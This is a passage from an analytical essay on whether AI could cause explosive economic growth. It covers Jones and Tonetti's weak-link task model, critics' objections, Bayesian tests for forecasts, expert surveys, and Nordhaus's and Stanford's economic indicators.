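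The automation rate is a bigger worry. No agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks for a sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By these estimates, people did 67% of private-business tasks in 1950 and 19% in 2023, an average decline of 1.7% a year. The instructions exclude tasks that did not exist in 1950, so new kinds of human work cannot slow the measured rate. The instructions for motor vehicles also include a question about what fraction of farms had automated each task, evidently left over from the agricultural version.

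Here is how the private-business results change with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Machines' lead (points a year) | TFP growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| Elasticity 0.3 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| Elasticity 0.3, half the automation rate | 0.1 | close to 0% |

Jones and Tonetti give the first three figures for lost growth, and the last follows from their equation. The main finding holds across a wide range of elasticities, but it nearly disappears if ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation is twice the true pace. In the January draft, they called this measure the "weak link" in their results and said they planned to improve it.

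### What free software would be worth

The low elasticity between tasks explains why large advances in one area can have small effects on the total. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity between tasks. Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy about 2% richer. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred 0.3, the gain is just under 1%.

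The gain rises steeply as the share approaches 100%.

| Share of GDP made free | Output multiplied by, σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 |

Jones and Tonetti use the 33% row for cognitive work because they assume this work earns half of all labour income. Infinitely productive AI that could do any job done on a computer would then raise output by only about 19%. According to Conversable Economist, the journal version of Jones's essay also gets 19%, but it counts cognitive work as half of the economy's inputs, which implies an elasticity of about 0.2.

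In this calculation, the displaced workers stay idle. If half the workforce moved from desk jobs to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, those tasks would have twice as much labour. The same production function then gives a gain of 48% instead of 19%. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula produces larger numbers partly because it assumes that workers can move this way. Even the 48% gain happens only once, and spread over 20 years it adds about two percentage points to annual growth.

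The elasticity has some independent support. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits, because firms can also respond to prices by changing which tasks they automate. They also point out that computers' share of income has fallen since 2000 while computing power has grown enormously, which is what a low elasticity predicts.

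### Simulating the next century

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They assume, in line with Bloom and colleagues, that ideas keep getting harder to find.

The baseline scenario assumes that AI continues the pattern seen in private business since 1950. A faster scenario assumes that machines across the whole economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry did. The results have changed from draft to draft.

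| Version (2026) | Machines' lead, minimum across sectors | Baseline income above trend, 2040 | Baseline income above trend, 2060 | Growth in 2040, fast scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January draft | 5 points | 4% | 19% | – |
| March draft | 3 points | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May slides | – | 4% | 15% | 13.0% |

The trend is steady growth of 2% a year. In Jones's May slides, baseline growth rises to only 2.3% by 2040 and 3.0% by 2080.

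The baseline has three variants. In the first, machines eventually take over every task and income explodes, after roughly two centuries by Balsinde's account. In the second, the last 3% of tasks are never automated, and growth ends up at the slow rate at which people improve. In the third, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths look the same for about 75 years, so no one could tell from GDP figures which one the economy was on until around 2100.

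The third variant is on a knife-edge in the March draft. Its fate depends on a number Φ, which measures how strongly extra output feeds back into further growth. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, income per person eventually grows at a steady rate of

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95 and assume population growth of 1% a year, which gives an eventual growth rate of 19%. The economy would take far more than a century to get near that rate. With Φ at 0.90 the eventual rate would be 9%, and at 0.97 it would be 32%. Nobody can measure Φ to within a few hundredths, so the baseline's eventual growth rate is close to unknowable, though its slow start is a more robust result.

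Even the modest rise in growth in the early decades comes partly from the March simulations' assumption that a drag on productivity will slowly fade to zero. The historical data imply that "other" productivity, which includes any growing misallocation of resources, has been shrinking by 0.6% a year. Ending that decline would eventually add 0.6 percentage points to annual growth without any help from AI, about as much as the whole rise in baseline growth up to 2060.

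In the fast scenario, Φ is about 2 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. With a scale exponent of Φ − 1 and initial growth of 4.2%, the simple hyperbolic formula would give an explosion after 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 years because the tasks people still do are weak links, which hold back total output until machines take them over.

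This scenario starts in 2020 with growth already above 4%, and the American economy has not grown that fast. If machines everywhere only now began improving at the computer industry's pace, growth would reach 13% in the mid-2040s.

### Could AI break the pattern?

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks even the fast scenario is too slow and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. He argues that AI became general-purpose about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer learning between tasks, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show the effect. He points to the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. He also expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and sees ordinary hardware engineering as the main obstacle.

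Jones and Tonetti say people will probably keep doing some kinds of work for several more decades, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated building. McCluskey expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any such task that growth requires. He accepts that people may still care for dementia patients, but says the economy can expand without it. That claim is doubtful for GDP, because a Baumol effect would give human care a rising share of spending and lower measured growth.

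McCluskey also says the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. He is right that slow-improving people would no longer limit growth, and growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model when machines take over every task. But he expects energy to be among the next constraints. With a low elasticity, scarce energy would hold back output just as scarce labour does, although an economy can build power stations faster than it can raise workers.

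No past episode supports automation on McCluskey's timetable. For the share of tasks done by humans to fall from 19% in 2023 to 1% in 2030, about 34% of the remaining tasks would have to be automated every year, roughly eight times the rate in the computer industry. This doesn't rule out his timetable, since he claims that AI differs from earlier machines. But most of his case depends on robots, and progress on computer-based tasks is indirect evidence about them.

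Jones has conceded part of the point. According to the newsletter Future Economist, he said at a talk in Berkeley that technologists deserve more trust because they had been right about AI's development in recent years, but that they might overlook obstacles to using it widely. His slides give the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after several finished a desert race run by DARPA, the American military research agency. Jones and Tonetti describe their two scenarios as extremes and expect a mixture of them, so McCluskey's forecast lies outside the range they consider.

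### Working around the bottleneck

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a different objection. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. Real firms would aim their research at their bottlenecks, since removing the most costly ones would gain them the most. If inventors can choose their targets, the last human tasks might be automated much sooner than the historical pattern suggests. How much sooner depends on whether those tasks remain because nobody has tried hard to automate them or because they are hard to automate. People have put enormous effort into automating some of them, such as driving, for decades.

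The model also assumes that either a machine or a person does each task alone. Coey notes that people often use AI as a partner, so better machines could make workers faster at the tasks that limit output. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their tasks by only 0.5% a year, a figure they chose partly by introspection. If AI assistance raised that rate to 2%, the tasks that are never automated would limit growth much less.

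The weak-link model partly answers the objection that firms will reorganise work to avoid the bottleneck. It counts a new way of doing an old task as higher productivity at that task. Farmers, for example, have tilled soil by hand, then with an ox, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. But the model doesn't let firms eliminate a task, so it rules out the possibility that a firm could avoid the bottleneck by redesigning its product to make a slow human step unnecessary.

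Coey adds that numbers estimated from the past 40 years or more may no longer hold with AI. Ideas could become easier to find if AI helps scientists search and combine earlier work. He would also change the model to separate AI research from other research, so that better AI could speed up its own improvement, and to let the economy build up digital workers as a distinct kind of labour. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' model separates several kinds of research, and it gives much faster acceleration. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building and calibrating a model that includes them.

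### Measurements that would separate the forecasts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about the pace of AI progress. Higher scores on AI benchmarks would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved.

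A direct count of the tasks that people still do would be more useful. Starting from 19%, the human share after five years would be about 17.5% at the historical rate of automation, 15.6% at 4% a year, and 2% at the rate implied by McCluskey's timetable. An annual survey of workplaces could confirm or rule out his forecast within a few years. Telling the other two rates apart would take longer, because the gap between them is probably smaller than the error in any such survey.

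Better historical counts matter as well. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for the strength of the feedback:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

Φ equals 1 when machines take over 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year, which is close to the 1.7% that ChatGPT's answers imply for private business. If the true rate is half that, Φ is about 0.57 and long-run growth in income per person is little more than 1% a year. Researchers could check the rate by having experts in each industry grade a sample of the same tasks.

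To test the elasticity, economists could look at firms where AI has made one kind of work nearly free. If that work was 10% of costs and the elasticity is 0.3, the formula predicts that output will rise by about 5% with the other inputs unchanged. Gains several times larger would suggest that firms can work around their weak links. Testing Coey's point about joint work requires measuring how much AI tools speed people up at tasks machines cannot yet do alone. For physical work, the key comparison is between a worker's hourly wage and the full cost of an hour of robot labour in ordinary homes and on building sites, including supervision and repairs.

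## Deciding in advance what would count as evidence

An observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. If an observation is twice as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, seeing it doubles the odds in favour of the first. World growth of 3% in 2030 would fit almost every view in this debate. People who expect an explosion in 2060 and people who expect none both predict it, so seeing it would not show which of them is right.

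Forecasters have to write these probabilities down before they see the results, because afterwards they can make almost any result fit their theory. When population stopped growing hyperbolically, for example, falling birth rates were treated as an exception to the theory.

### A worked update

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance to explosive growth by 2035, 35% to a later explosion and 50% to none, and world growth then stays below 4% through 2030.

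| Hypothesis | Belief now | Chance of growth below 4% through 2030 | Product | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion by 2035 | 15% | 0.50 | 0.075 | 8% |
| Later explosion | 35% | 0.98 | 0.343 | 38% |
| No explosion | 50% | 0.99 | 0.495 | 54% |

The products add up to 0.913, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Observing slow growth nearly halves the probability of an early explosion but slightly raises that of a later one. The chance of an explosion at any date falls only from 50% to 46%.

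The most important input is the 0.50, which depends on how much warning an explosion would give. On a hyperbolic curve with a scale exponent of 0.55, annual growth takes 39 years to rise from 4% to 30%. To reach 30% by 2035 along that curve, the world economy would already have to be growing at about 12% a year. An early explosion would therefore require a sudden departure from the historical curve, for example because of an automated sector that is still too small to show up in the totals.

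Suppose that sector doubles every year while everything else grows at 3%. World growth passes 4% when the sector makes up about 1% of output, and 30% when it makes up 28%, about five and a half years later. So for growth to stay below 4% through 2030 and still pass 30% by the end of 2035, the sector would have to more than double every year. A forecaster who finds growth that fast implausible should use a number well below 0.50. With 0.20, the belief in an early explosion drops to about 3%.

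Treating each slow year as separate evidence would be a mistake. A commenter in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* argues that acceleration comes in clusters, so a stagnant period makes further stagnation more likely, and that this should push back Roodman's explosion date by at least 20 to 40 years. If that's right, one slow year makes the next more probable on every hypothesis, and multiplying five annual likelihood ratios would exaggerate the evidence. Assigning one probability to the whole period, as in the table, avoids this problem.

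### One fast year

If world growth reaches 6% in some year before 2031, the strength of that evidence will depend on how often such years happen without an explosion.

| Hypothesis | Belief now | Chance of a 6% year from any cause | Belief afterwards | Chance of a 6% year with ordinary causes excluded | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion by 2035 | 15% | 0.40 | 59% | 0.35 | 90% |
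| Later explosion | 35% | 0.05 | 17% | 0.01 | 6% |
| No explosion | 50% | 0.05 | 24% | 0.005 | 4% |

Recovery from a slump is the most common false sign of accelerating growth. The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and grew by about 6% in 2021. Output in 2021 was therefore only about 3% higher than in 2019, less than two ordinary years of growth would have added. Comparing each year's output with the previous peak removes this effect.

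Catch-up growth can also raise world growth without any advance in technology. If countries producing 40% of world output grew at 12%, the peak rate of the East Asian economies, and the rest grew at 2%, world growth would be 6%. We can test for this by checking whether growth has also risen in the frontier economies.

Statistical agencies also revise their first estimates for years, and accounting changes can look like changes in production. Ireland's official GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, mostly because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there. World GDP is harder to distort this way, but a forecaster should still wait for revised figures before making a large update.

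The first example also implicitly excluded these ordinary causes. World growth averaged 3.8% in the 2000s in Roodman's series, and some single years passed 4%, so 0.98 and 0.99 are too high without exclusions. Lowering both to 0.85 changes the final belief in an early explosion only slightly, from 8% to 9%. False alarms matter much more when a fast year does occur, because a fast year is strong evidence only if such years are rare without an explosion.

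### Writing a test that can fail

A usable growth forecast specifies the data series, the threshold, how long growth must stay above it, the deadline, and which version of the data counts. For example:

*In two consecutive years before 2036, GWP will be at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, according to the IMF's purchasing-power figures as published two years after the second of those years.*

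The choice of series matters because purchasing-power figures give more weight to poorer countries, which often grow faster than rich ones. The second year matters because growth in an explosion is supposed to cause further growth, so a single year at 30% followed by one at 3% would not count.

Karger and colleagues asked respondents for the "annualized change, in percent" of inflation-adjusted US GDP over the five years from the start of 2025 and the five years from the start of 2045. They supplied the formula and named the official US data series that will be used to judge the forecasts. Averaging over five years reduces the effect of a single boom or recession, although starting in a slump can still make growth look too high. They didn't specify which release of the figures counts. When forecasts are around 2.5% and differ by only a few tenths of a point, a later revision could change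 which forecast was right.

A forecast about 2100 also needs earlier checkpoints, such as growth of 10%, so that the people who made it can be held to it. On the hyperbolic curve above, growth passes 10% about 12 years before it passes 30%. With an automated sector that doubles every year, the gap is about two and a half years. If growth is still 3% in the late 2030s, forecasters who expect a gradual explosion by 2050 should therefore start to doubt their forecast, but those who expect a sudden one need not.

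Many forecasts apply only if AI reaches some level of ability. People can test such a forecast only if they can tell whether AI has reached that level without looking at GDP. Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that drives growth of 20–30% a year, so "Transformative AI will bring about a tenfold rise in growth" is almost true by definition. Karger and colleagues did better by describing abilities. In their "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can assist in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today.

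The threshold is a separate choice, and the following tests can give different verdicts on the same history.

| Test | Growth required (% a year) | Could a rebound pass? | Time needed to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP grows 30% in a year | 30 | Yes | One year |
| GWP is 30% above its previous peak | 30 | No | One year |
| GWP doubles within four years | 19 on average | Only after an enormous collapse | Up to four years |
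| Frontier income per person grows at twice its trend for ten years | 4 on average | Only after a deep slump | Ten years |

Davidson uses the 30% threshold, to which Erdil and Besiroglu add the comparison to an earlier peak. They also require statistics at least as good as those of today's frontier economies, and that properly account for new kinds of products. This condition is sensible because an economy changing that fast would be making many things that had no price the year before.

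An economy that grew at 20% a year for decades would pass the doubling test without ever reaching 30% growth. One that grew by 30% once and then by 3% a year for three years would pass the peak test, but would be only 42% larger after four years. The last test in the table would detect a change much sooner, but it isn't a test of explosive growth. Davidson's "standard story", the view that recent trends will continue, is consistent with frontier growth rising to 4%.

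Neither side's main forecast covers growth rates between about 4% and 30%. In the worked update, an economy growing at 10% forever would count as "no explosion", although it would be the largest change in growth ever recorded. A forecaster who considers this plausible should give it its own hypothesis, because otherwise early signs of 10% growth will look like evidence for 30%.

### What forecasters have concluded

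Davidson gives some weight both to the steady growth of the last 150 years and to the longer record of acceleration. He favors the steady trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and gives the longer record more weight the further ahead he looks. He calls his starting view the "ignorance story". Growth rates have risen greatly before, and without a deeper understanding of why, he would neither rule out another rise nor confidently expect one. He then adjusts this view in light of growth theory and the objections to it.

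Erdil and Besiroglu report that he ended up with a tentative 30% chance of explosive growth this century, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. Such a condition is easy to overlook. Someone who accepted the 30% and gave such AI an 80% chance of arriving would put the overall probability at about 24%, plus a little for explosive growth from other causes. Erdil and Besiroglu's own even odds cover both widespread automation and the explosion that follows. Karger and colleagues describe those odds as conditional on AI that can broadly replace human labour, which makes them a considerably weaker claim.

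According to Davidson, Cotra estimated in her draft report about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Because she defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, these are also growth forecasts, and they are far more confident than his.

Economists have generally been much more sceptical. Davidson found one survey of growth to 2100 in which every expert was at least 90% sure that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. Their mean forecast was 2.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. He notes that the respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, saw growth data only for the twentieth century and were not asked about explosive growth.

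The question was also a poor way to find out whether experts expected a late explosion, because it used a long-run average. If income grew at 2% for 75 years and then at 30% for five, the average would be only 3.6%. An expert could therefore have expected an explosion in the 2090s and still answered "below 5%", though probably few did.

Karger and colleagues' survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, asked directly about fast AI progress. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The table gives median forecasts of annual US growth, with ranges in brackets from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th-percentile forecast.

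| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5%) | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.2–6.5%) | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0%) | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |

Economists gave the scenario of rapid AI progress a 14% chance on average, which partly explains their modest overall forecasts. But even when they assumed rapid progress, their median forecast for the late 2040s was only one percentage point higher. They mostly cited the decades that earlier technologies took to spread, along with shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political instability.

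No group's median is anywhere near 30%, but there are some large disagreements within groups. A quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s under rapid progress, and a quarter gave at least a one-in-ten chance to growth above about 16%. Karger and colleagues capped the published distributions at 10% to limit the influence of outliers, so we can't tell from them how much probability anyone put on 30%.

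Some of the low forecasts also reflect fear of catastrophe rather than doubts about AI. Respondents were to enter −100% if human economic activity had ceased. At least one economist and one superforecaster gave that as their 10th-percentile forecast for 2050, while also expecting very fast growth if things went well.

In a later survey round in February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular expert panel gave higher odds of rapid AI progress, but the growth forecasts changed little. Computer scientists on the panel expected 5.5% growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have anchored on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. Davidson made a similar complaint about the older survey. Neither can say how different the answers would have been if respondents had seen a graph covering ten thousand years.

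The forecasts conditional on rapid AI progress are the most useful for testing. The median economist gave a 90% chance that, if AI reaches that level by 2030, American growth will still be below 7% in the late 2040s. That outcome should come close to refuting the view that AI at that level would cause an explosion within a decade or so. The overall forecasts are less useful for distinguishing the two views, because slow growth might just mean that AI progress was slow.

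### Who has to prove what

The case for starting from the last 150 years is that the data are good and come from economies like ours, with companies, research laboratories and falling birth rates. Growth of 30% is far above anything in that record. Anyone who forecasts it is predicting a break in one of the steadiest trends in economics, and should have to show why AI will break that trend when electricity and computers did not.

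Someone who considers the changes over ten thousand years, however, can say that the steady period is the exception. Davidson argues that 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another increase in the growth rate.

The same long record can give very different starting estimates, depending on whether one counts years or doublings of the economy. In the series that Davidson uses, the growth rate rose tenfold twice between 5000 BCE and about 1900. Two rises in seven thousand years suggest a chance of about 2% for another by 2100. But the economy doubled only about ten times in that period, and it has doubled more than five times since. Two rises in about 15 doublings suggest a chance of about one in three by 2100, if the economy grows at 3% a year and so doubles three more times. Both calculations are crude because they rest on two gradual changes and some very poor data.

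Counting in years makes sense if whatever raises growth arrives at random, regardless of population, while counting in doublings makes sense if larger economies produce more ideas. Choosing between them therefore requires an assumption about the feedback loop between people and ideas, and evidence about that loop should affect the choice.

Forum participants disagreed similarly about whether Nordhaus's tests, which use a few decades of modern statistics, should outweigh Roodman's extrapolation. One thought that economic evidence alone would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but wouldn't dismiss an early one. This commenter thought Nordhaus used a small amount of short-term data and a model with stronger assumptions about technological change. Another pointed out that Roodman's model includes randomness explicitly, while Nordhaus's describes production in more detail, so neither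 is more detailed in every respect.

Both sides can claim too much, which is easy to miss when only one is given the burden of proof. A forecast of 30% growth by 2035 needs strong evidence, and so does 99% confidence that growth won't reach 30% this century. An event twenty times as likely with an explosion on the way as without one would raise a 2% probability of an explosion to 29%, and a one-in-three probability to 91%. Another few years of 3% growth would barely change either estimate.

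## Reading the economic indicators

In Nordhaus's model of AI-driven growth, capital receives a rising share of national income and firms put more of their capital into computing long before growth becomes explosive. Nordhaus looked for these early signs in American statistics. He circulated a draft in 2015, revised it in January 2017 and published the article in 2021.

In *Tracking the economic singularity*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists the six tests in the 2021 article and updates three of them every month, along with indicators of its own. The table compares Nordhaus's results in the 2017 revision, which used data up to about 2015, with the lab's ratings for July 2026.

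| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not tracked |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive | Mild on two measures, strong on one |
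| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Not tracked |

The number of tests varies between versions. The 2017 revision introduces five tests and then adds the last one. A summary in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* omits the elasticity and mismeasurement tests but includes falling prices for capital goods and faster wage growth.

Stanford's ratings need careful interpretation because a series can receive a "strong" rating just by continuing to rise at its old pace. For each series, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, then simulates where the series would be now if the trend had stopped in 2010. A reading higher than 80% of the simulated values counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one higher than 95% counts as strong evidence. The lab chose this rule deliberately because it regards a persistent trend as evidence, but a persistent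 trend does not show that growth is accelerating.

Six of the lab's 12 indicators are neutral, four are mild and two are strong. If all the trends had stopped in 2010, chance alone would put two or three of the 12 in the mild or strong categories. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation so far.

### Productivity

If AI is about to transform growth, output per worker and total factor productivity (TFP) should grow faster and faster. Nordhaus found instead that US TFP growth, in a series beginning in 1890, peaked in the 1950s and was only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. He called this test decidedly negative, but noted that a positive result would not have proved much, since productivity growth can rise for many reasons.

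Labour productivity has since picked up. It rose 2.9% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the investment firm GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026). Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, which reports the official figures, gives growth of 2.8% over the year to the last quarter of 2025, but 2.2% from the 2024 average to the 2025 average. The Stanford lab sees no break from recent levels in either labour productivity or TFP.

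The pickup in productivity growth may have little to do with technology. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares growth through 2025 with growth in 2013–2019. Output grew at about the same pace in both periods, but labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly in the recent one. Firms might have learned to produce more with fewer people, or they might have kept more staff than they needed after the pandemic and then let the extra workers go. Those departures would raise output per hour without any new technology.

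CSIS also found that capital input grew more slowly. If firms were replacing workers with machines on a large scale, it should have grown faster. Slower growth in labour and capital can still raise measured TFP. Labour makes up about 65% of costs, so if output growth stays the same, a 1.3-point slowdown in labour input growth adds about 0.8 points to TFP growth. TFP growth can therefore come from cutting idle hours as well as from new ideas.

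### Capital's share of income

As machines replace people, more of the nation's income should go to the owners of machines and less to workers. Nordhaus measured capital's share as all income other than pay, for the whole economy and for nonfarm business. This share had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000.

To turn this trend into a date, he simulated an economy in which the workforce stays constant, information capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth there passes 20% a year, his definition of the singularity, at about the time capital's share passes 80%. Rising 0.47 percentage points a year, the American share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years depending on which years he used for the trend. The slower trend since 1990 would put the date after 2200.

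A straight-line projection is a poor way to look for acceleration, because it assumes that the share's growth won't speed up. In the earlier simulation with an elasticity of 2, capital's share rose from 30% to 72% in 20 years. So 2100 is the projected crossing date if the share keeps growing at the same pace.

The trend of 0.47 points a year is also close to what Nordhaus's own model produces early on. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows one-fifth as fast as the quality-adjusted amount of capital per worker. If capital improves by 10% a year and its quantity grows by 3%, the ratio grows by about 2.6% a year. If capital's share starts at 40%, it rises by about 0.6 points in the first year. A slowly rising share is therefore compatible with the early part of a path to explosive growth.

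Productivity data show that the United States was not on this path, which is a good reason to read the tests together. In the same model economy, output would grow by about 5.2% a year (40% of 13%) from the start. The United States has never grown nearly that fast with a constant workforce.

Capital's share is still rising. The Stanford lab rates this as strong evidence, though it describes the rise as a continuation of the old trend. Official pay data for 2025 also suggest a rise. Labour's share falls when labour costs per unit of output rise more slowly than prices, and Used Car News reports that these costs rose by 1.3% over the year. If output prices rose by 2.5%, labour's share fell by 1.2%, or about 0.7 percentage points if workers receive 60% of income. That is faster than Nordhaus's trend, but profits vary too much from year to year for one year's change to mean much.

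Capital's share can also rise without automation, if firms earn higher profits because they face less competition or if rents go up. Nordhaus mentions housing and measurement errors as possible causes of the rise in capital's share, and he considers his estimate of that rise an upper bound.

A measure designed by the lab is more closely related to the growth-explosion argument. It calculates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to capital and how much to workers, across the whole supply chain. If capital received the entire dollar, machines would be building machines without human labour, and the number of workers would no longer limit the number of machines. By this measure, capital's share is flat or slightly falling for electronics, and the highest share in any industry is lower than it was earlier this century. So the rise in capital's overall share does not seem to come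 from the industries that would have to automate first.

### The price and quantity of capital

Nordhaus's tests include the price of capital goods, according to the forum summary. If machines keep getting cheaper, each year's savings buy more of them, and an economy in which machines can replace workers can expand quickly. Computers have become enormously cheaper, but according to the summary, the cost of other capital was falling relatively slowly. Stanford doesn't track these prices, which could mislead in either direction. Cheaper imports can lower them without faster technical progress, and a rush to build data centres can raise the price of chips and electrical equipment just as AI becomes more productive.

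Nordhaus also expected the capital stock to rise ever faster relative to output. The ratio had instead fallen slowly since 1960, although information capital had risen modestly relative to output. The Stanford lab leaves this test out because it isn't clear which way the ratio should move. It might rise at first if capital builds up before automation raises output much, but it should fall once automation is extensive and each unit of capital produces more output.

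The simulations in the earlier section on growth models show how much it matters which measure of capital we use. The price of machines halves every five years in both economies below, but growth explodes in the one with an elasticity of 2 and dies away in the one with an elasticity of 0.5. The table gives each economy's ratio of capital to output, starting at 1, measured in two ways. The quality-adjusted ratio counts what the machines can do, and the other ratio values them at current prices.

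| Year | Quality-adjusted, explosion | Quality-adjusted, no explosion | Current prices, explosion | Current prices, no explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 5.7 | 11 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 10 | 45 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The quality-adjusted ratio, which Nordhaus used, rises in both economies and rises more in the one that stagnates, because machines accumulate there without producing much. A rising ratio would therefore be poor evidence of a coming explosion. When the ratio is measured at current prices, the two economies diverge, but only after a decade or more, and a falling ratio is the sign of an explosion. Stanford was right to drop the test in its original form.

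Nordhaus tested the elasticity of substitution, the number that distinguishes these economies. He found that the elasticity between capital and labour was close to 1, but he could not tell from the data whether it was above or below 1. The evidence suggested that the elasticity between information capital and other inputs was above 1, though it may have been below 1 for computers and other equipment since 2000. Such estimates describe machines that firms have already used, so they can stay low until new machines can do whole jobs.

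### Computing's share of spending and investment

If the economy is approaching a singularity, information capital should make up a growing share of the capital stock and eventually almost all of it. Nordhaus found that its share of private assets was rising, especially for software and other intellectual property, although the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen. Extrapolating the 1960–2012 trend, he found that information capital's share would not reach 80% within a century.

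The latest figures are higher. Software and research together are still a growing share of business assets, which the Stanford lab rates as strong evidence. Information-processing equipment has also recovered, but only to the share of business equipment it last had in the early 2000s. That earlier peak is a warning, because it came after the internet investment boom and Nordhaus found that TFP grew by only 1.0% a year in the years that followed.

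Consumer spending provides a related test, because products whose prices fall fastest would pull up total growth if people spent a growing share of their money on them. Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share of spending, which reduced consumption growth by around 0.1 percentage points a year. The combined share of six information categories, including telephones and internet services, however, rose in every period as their prices fell. But when he looked at the six separately, he found no consistent sign that consumers readily switch to whatever gets cheaper.

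### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it, because building a data centre counts as investment. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter) puts capital spending by the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025 and reports forecasts of roughly double that in 2026. With American GDP at roughly $31 trillion, that is about 1.2% of GDP in 2025 and a forecast 2.4% in 2026. These percentages only roughly measure American AI investment, because the firms also build abroad and spend on other things, and many smaller firms invest in AI too.

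Economists disagree about how much this spending contributed to growth. Some attribute half or more of American growth in 2025 to it, while others attribute almost none, as Ovide (2026) reports in *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth*. Much of the dispute is about imports. If a firm buys a $30,000 processor from Taiwan, American investment rises by $30,000, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract from GDP. The purchase adds nothing to American GDP until the processor produces something, whereas constructing the building that houses it adds to GDP immediately.

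Suppose firms increase their spending on AI infrastructure by $380 billion in 2026 and half of the increase goes on imports. The other half adds about 0.6 percentage points to growth that year. If firms spend the same amount in 2027, that spending adds nothing to growth that year, because growth depends on the change in spending. Construction therefore adds to growth only while spending keeps rising, whereas using AI could add to growth even after construction stops.

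Construction can also raise measured productivity. GSFM argues that AI investment has increased output while requiring little labour, and that because employment hardly grew in 2025, output per hour was bound to rise. On this account, the rise is mostly arithmetic and doesn't mean that AI has made people better at their jobs.

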